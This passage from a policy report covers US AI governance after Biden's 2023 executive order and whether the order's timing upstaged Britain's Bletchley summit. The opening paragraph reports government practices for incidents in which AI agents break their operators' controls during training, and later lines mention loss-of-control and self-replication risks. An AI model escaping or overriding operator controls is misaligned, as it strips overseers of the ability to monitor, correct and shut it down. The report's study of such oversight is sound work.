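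In October it issued ten practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' controls during training or testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers monitor their agents, keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity and notify the government. All ten practices are voluntary, including the notification, unlike the reports that Biden's order required.

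The center is weak as an institution and lost two directors in four months. The administration fired the first in April 2026, days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

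In the same story, two former officials said the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Without published results, outsiders have little way to tell which is happening.

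### The documents that outlived the order

NIST's guidance survived the revocation better than the reporting rules did. NIST has its own authority from Congress to write voluntary standards, so the legal basis for the documents did not depend on Biden's order. Workshop slides from NIST (2026) still listed the secure-software companion among the agency's AI work in January 2026, along with Dioptra, a program NIST released in July 2024 for testing how models hold up under attack. NIST also kept the generative-AI companion available after the revocation. The parent framework predates the order, but Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

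The misuse guidance was still a draft when the order ended, but the center has since returned to the benchmark task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on how to run and report automated tests of language models, was open for comment until March 2026. In November the center published another draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces. The draft covers uplift, the extent to which people do better at a task with AI than without it, which is close to the question about bioweapons in Biden's order. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

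## Was the order timed to upstage Britain's Bletchley summit?

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the Bletchley summit to get governments discussing the most advanced AI before the next generation of models came out, and to show that Britain could lead the discussion. His representative for the event, the technology investor Matt Clifford, explained the reasoning to members of Parliament a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and nobody could predict what they would be able to do. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, he said Sunak had seen a limited window in which Britain was "small and nimble enough" to act.

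Sunak had political reasons as well. His Conservative Party was polling badly, with an election due by January 2025. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought he needed the summit "to project success at home," according to Nover, in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*

But Britain could not do much without the United States, where most of the leading developers were. British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American figure, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Sunak therefore sought Biden's backing before he went ahead.

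### From June to November 2023

| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| June | Sunak visited Washington and sought support for a summit | Biden agreed to work with Britain on AI safety |
| 26 October | Sunak announced a British AI safety institute | Biden went over the final order with his aides; the White House announced Harris's trip |
| 30 October | Joined the other G7 countries in a code of conduct for AI developers | Joined the same code; Biden signed the order |
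| 1 November | Opened the summit, where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration | Harris spoke at the US embassy in London; Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US institute at Bletchley |
| 2 November | Sunak announced an agreement on testing models before release | Harris attended the summit |

The declaration was the first statement on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) signed by both the United States and China. Clifford told the committee that it covered both catastrophic risks, such as help with building a bioweapon, and wider harms to society. All 28 countries agreed to support a scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Fewer governments joined the testing agreement, in which nine developers promised to let the governments of the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia test their next models for the most extreme risks.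 China was not part of that agreement. South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits.

Clifford said these results were near the upper end of what the organizers had hoped for that summer. They had never aimed for binding rules. Sunak said countries shouldn't rush to regulate AI, and his AI minister said the government planned no AI bill for the coming session of Parliament. But Biden had just signed an order that required companies to report to the government. That difference would have been visible even if he had signed it a month earlier.

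### Harris's speech

Harris gave her speech about 50 miles from Bletchley during the summit's first day. *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) began with the dangers that Sunak had stressed. She said that AI could enable huge cyberattacks or help design bioweapons, and that people call such threats existential because they could end humanity. She agreed that they demanded global action, then turned to threats that already cause harm and that "to many people, also feel existential." Her examples were an older man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because biased facial recognition picked him out. She added that a flood of AI-made disinformation is an existential threat to democracy.

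Harris was using "existential" in two senses. In debates about AI safety, an existential threat usually means one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, while the father in prison faces the ruin of his own life. She partly acknowledged the difference by saying "feel existential." Her moral point was that harm to people now deserves as much urgency as a catastrophe that may never happen. But the comparison does not show that one policy can deal with both, since testing an unreleased language model for knowledge of pathogens does not help a man whom police software has misidentified.

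Harris concluded from these examples that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk," from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. She gave this definition in an embassy speech on the opening day of an "AI Safety Summit," so it was also a claim about what the delegates ought to be discussing.

Clifford disputed the criticism. He told reporters at Bletchley that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown" because companies were already training far more powerful models. He later pointed out to the committee that the summit had held sessions on bias, discrimination and election interference, and he agreed that bias was a safety risk.

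This answers part of Harris's case, because catastrophic risks may be close and the agenda was broader than its critics suggested. But she objected mainly to which harms get attention, and only partly to claims about when they arrive. Sunak himself had drawn attention to the extreme cases in his speech of 26 October, when he warned of an unlikely possibility that "humanity could lose control of AI completely," according to a Washington Post article that ITPro Today republished.

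The two governments were closer in policy than in rhetoric. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile, quotes Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who led work on the order, as saying of present and future harms, "My job is to lose sleep over both." Clifford held almost the same position. The order also required red-team results on bioweapons, hacking and self-replication, which were closer to Sunak's concerns than to those in Harris's speech.

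Harris also said she wanted American domestic policy to serve as "a model for global policy," because AI developed in one country can affect billions of people elsewhere. This is a good reason for other countries to care about American rules, but it doesn't show that they should copy them. They could instead demand a say in how the United States writes its rules. Harris did promise to work on common norms with allies, the G7 and the United Nations.

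She announced the US AI Safety Institute and draft guidance on how federal agencies use AI. She also reported that 30 countries had joined an American set of principles on military AI, which call for legal review and compliance with humanitarian law, and that ten foundations had committed an initial $200 million to work on issues such as workers' rights, discrimination and international norms. Britain was one of the 30 countries, according to The National's *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI in the public interest* (2023), so Sunak's government had backed one of the initiatives that supposedly competed with his summit.

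The charge that Washington upstaged Bletchley combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the administration used the summit as a deadline, that it wanted to lead the world on AI, and that it meant to diminish Britain.

### The summit as a deadline

The order was probably timed for the summit. The most direct evidence is a Politico article by Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt, published on 1 November 2023. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, republished it the following July as *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off* (2024) to promote Harris's presidential campaign. Aides told Politico that Harris "doesn't like to come empty handed" on trips. Several officials said she had pressed colleagues to make sure she had announcements to make and a finished order to show. One recalled her asking in June for a timeline for finishing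 the order as fast as possible.

These officials spoke anonymously, and people around a vice president have an interest in crediting her. The June request, as the official recounted it, was about speed and did not mention Bletchley. Harris confirmed her attendance only the week before the summit, according to Gill's Institute for Government commentary *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*. She may have wanted a quick order in June for other reasons, and the London deadline may have come later.

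The dates fit well with the summit having served as a deadline. Biden met his aides on the Thursday before the summit to finalize the order, in a meeting that lasted 70 minutes instead of the planned 30 (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). He signed it on Monday, and Harris flew to Britain on Tuesday. At the ceremony, Biden said she would use the trip to highlight how America was "setting the standard" for AI safety (Biden and Harris, 2023, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment*).

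Cuéllar (2023), a summit participant, also wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that the event had "spurred other jurisdictions" to act faster, and gave the White House order as his first example. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and his staff had helped the British with parts of the summit, so he had some reason to think well of its influence.

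Biden also had reasons to act apart from Bletchley. Reed was already working on the administration's AI strategy in the spring, and he came to chair a White House meeting on AI scheduled three times a week. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled the president saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace," and attributed the hurry to the speed of the technology. Biden had also arranged to meet Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and a bipartisan group the day after the signing to discuss legislation.

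Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, recalled in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that the administration released the G7 code with Japan on the day Biden signed the order. The code drew heavily on the voluntary commitments that American companies had made in July 2023. Buchanan did not say whether officials had matched the dates on purpose, but Japan's timetable may also have influenced the choice of 30 October.

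The summit therefore seems to have shifted when Biden finished the order, perhaps by days or weeks, but there is no sign that it determined the order's contents.

### A bid for American leadership

American officials said openly that they wanted to lead on AI. The White House said Harris's trip was meant to "advance the Biden-Harris Administration's global leadership" on the technology. At the signing, Harris said the United States could build global consensus "in a way that no other country can." A Financial Times columnist, in a piece reposted on Today in the Markets, praised her honesty but was less impressed by her diplomacy.

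Aides were blunter to Politico, saying one of Harris's deliberate goals was to tell other countries, including Britain, that the American approach should be their blueprint. After the summit sessions, Harris (2023) said much the same on the record in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, describing the order as a model for other nations and calling American action, "potentially immodestly," inspiring and instructive to them.

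Some of the evidence cited at the time is weaker than it looks. Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, said the order referred to the summit under the heading "advancing American leadership abroad," according to the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety*. He took this as a sign that the United States knew it was the big player. But section 11 of the order, on American leadership abroad, does not mention the summit. Krasodomski was probably thinking of the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under almost exactly that heading, it says that Harris will speak at the summit "hosted by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak." Further down, it says that Biden's actions "support and complement" the summit and the work of Japan, India and the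 United Nations. Krasodomski was right about America's ambition to lead, but the White House also presented the order as a contribution to Britain's event.

Bloomberg quoted Raimondo's remark at Bletchley that "we will compete as nations" in an article on American reluctance to give ground, though it noted that she had also called for global solutions to global problems. In her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023), she mentions competition only in a subordinate clause: "Even as nations compete vigorously," they must look for common solutions. She then compares AI with nuclear weapons, on which rival superpowers had managed to cooperate. She may have put the point about competition more sharply when she spoke, but the passage was an argument for working together.

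### An attempt to diminish Britain?

Some British executives and lawmakers suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow the summit, according to *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023). "The US definitely cut across the summit," said Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe. He called the timing of the announcements insensitive because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead.

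Harris had invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy on 1 November, so some guests might have had to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of the London AI company Builder.ai, called this "a huge issue." A source in Britain's technology department said an American "policy blitz" during the summit was not necessarily bad, but added, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early."

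Bloomberg reported that Harris gave her speech away from the conference to allow for more press attention, and that her team was pleased with how much it got. This is the best evidence that the Americans knowingly competed with the summit for an audience, but it doesn't show that they wanted the summit to do badly. The day of the speech may simply reflect Harris's schedule. She was in London by the evening of 31 October and joined the leaders' sessions on 2 November, so 1 November was her only full day in the city. The closed-door meeting is harder to excuse, because its attendees included summit guests.

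The British had less reason to be surprised by the American institute. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had disclosed its plans months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official said the two governments had worked closely on the summit and the policy announcements. Sunak promised the "world's first" institute on 26 October, six days before the Americans announced theirs, which let him claim to be first. If the British official was right, Sunak may already have known about the American plans.

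Raimondo also announced the American institute at the summit. She welcomed its British counterpart and promised a formal partnership between them, which the two governments signed in 2024. A government trying to make the summit look unimportant would be unlikely to have launched a new institution there.

When Politico asked Sunak whether Washington had stolen his thunder, he replied, "I think actually the opposite," and said he was pleased that Biden and Harris had used the occasion of the summit for the order and the speech. When Harris visited Downing Street that evening, he called her speech "incredibly significant" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister*). The next day, with Harris seated beside him, he praised the American initiatives again (Green, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*).

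His praise is weak evidence, since a host who needs American cooperation can't easily criticize his most powerful guest. The statement about advance notice is stronger evidence because it is specific and other officials could have contradicted it. But it too came from an anonymous official whose government wanted to avoid the appearance of a quarrel.

There is good evidence that the administration was willing to take attention away from Sunak, but very little that it meant to weaken him. No American official in these accounts expressed that aim. Harris thanked Sunak for his "great leadership," and the United States signed his declaration and joined his testing agreement.

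Officials' later accounts do not point to a deliberate snub either. In the ChinaTalk interview, Clifford explained Bletchley's importance mostly in terms of China, which he thought was willing to talk because it felt behind in AI. In December 2024, Buchanan said the mantra of American diplomacy on AI had been to "lead with substance." He cited the G7 code, a United Nations resolution, the meetings of the safety institutes and the declaration on military AI, but not Bletchley. The omission looks more like indifference than hostility, though one interview answer is weak evidence.
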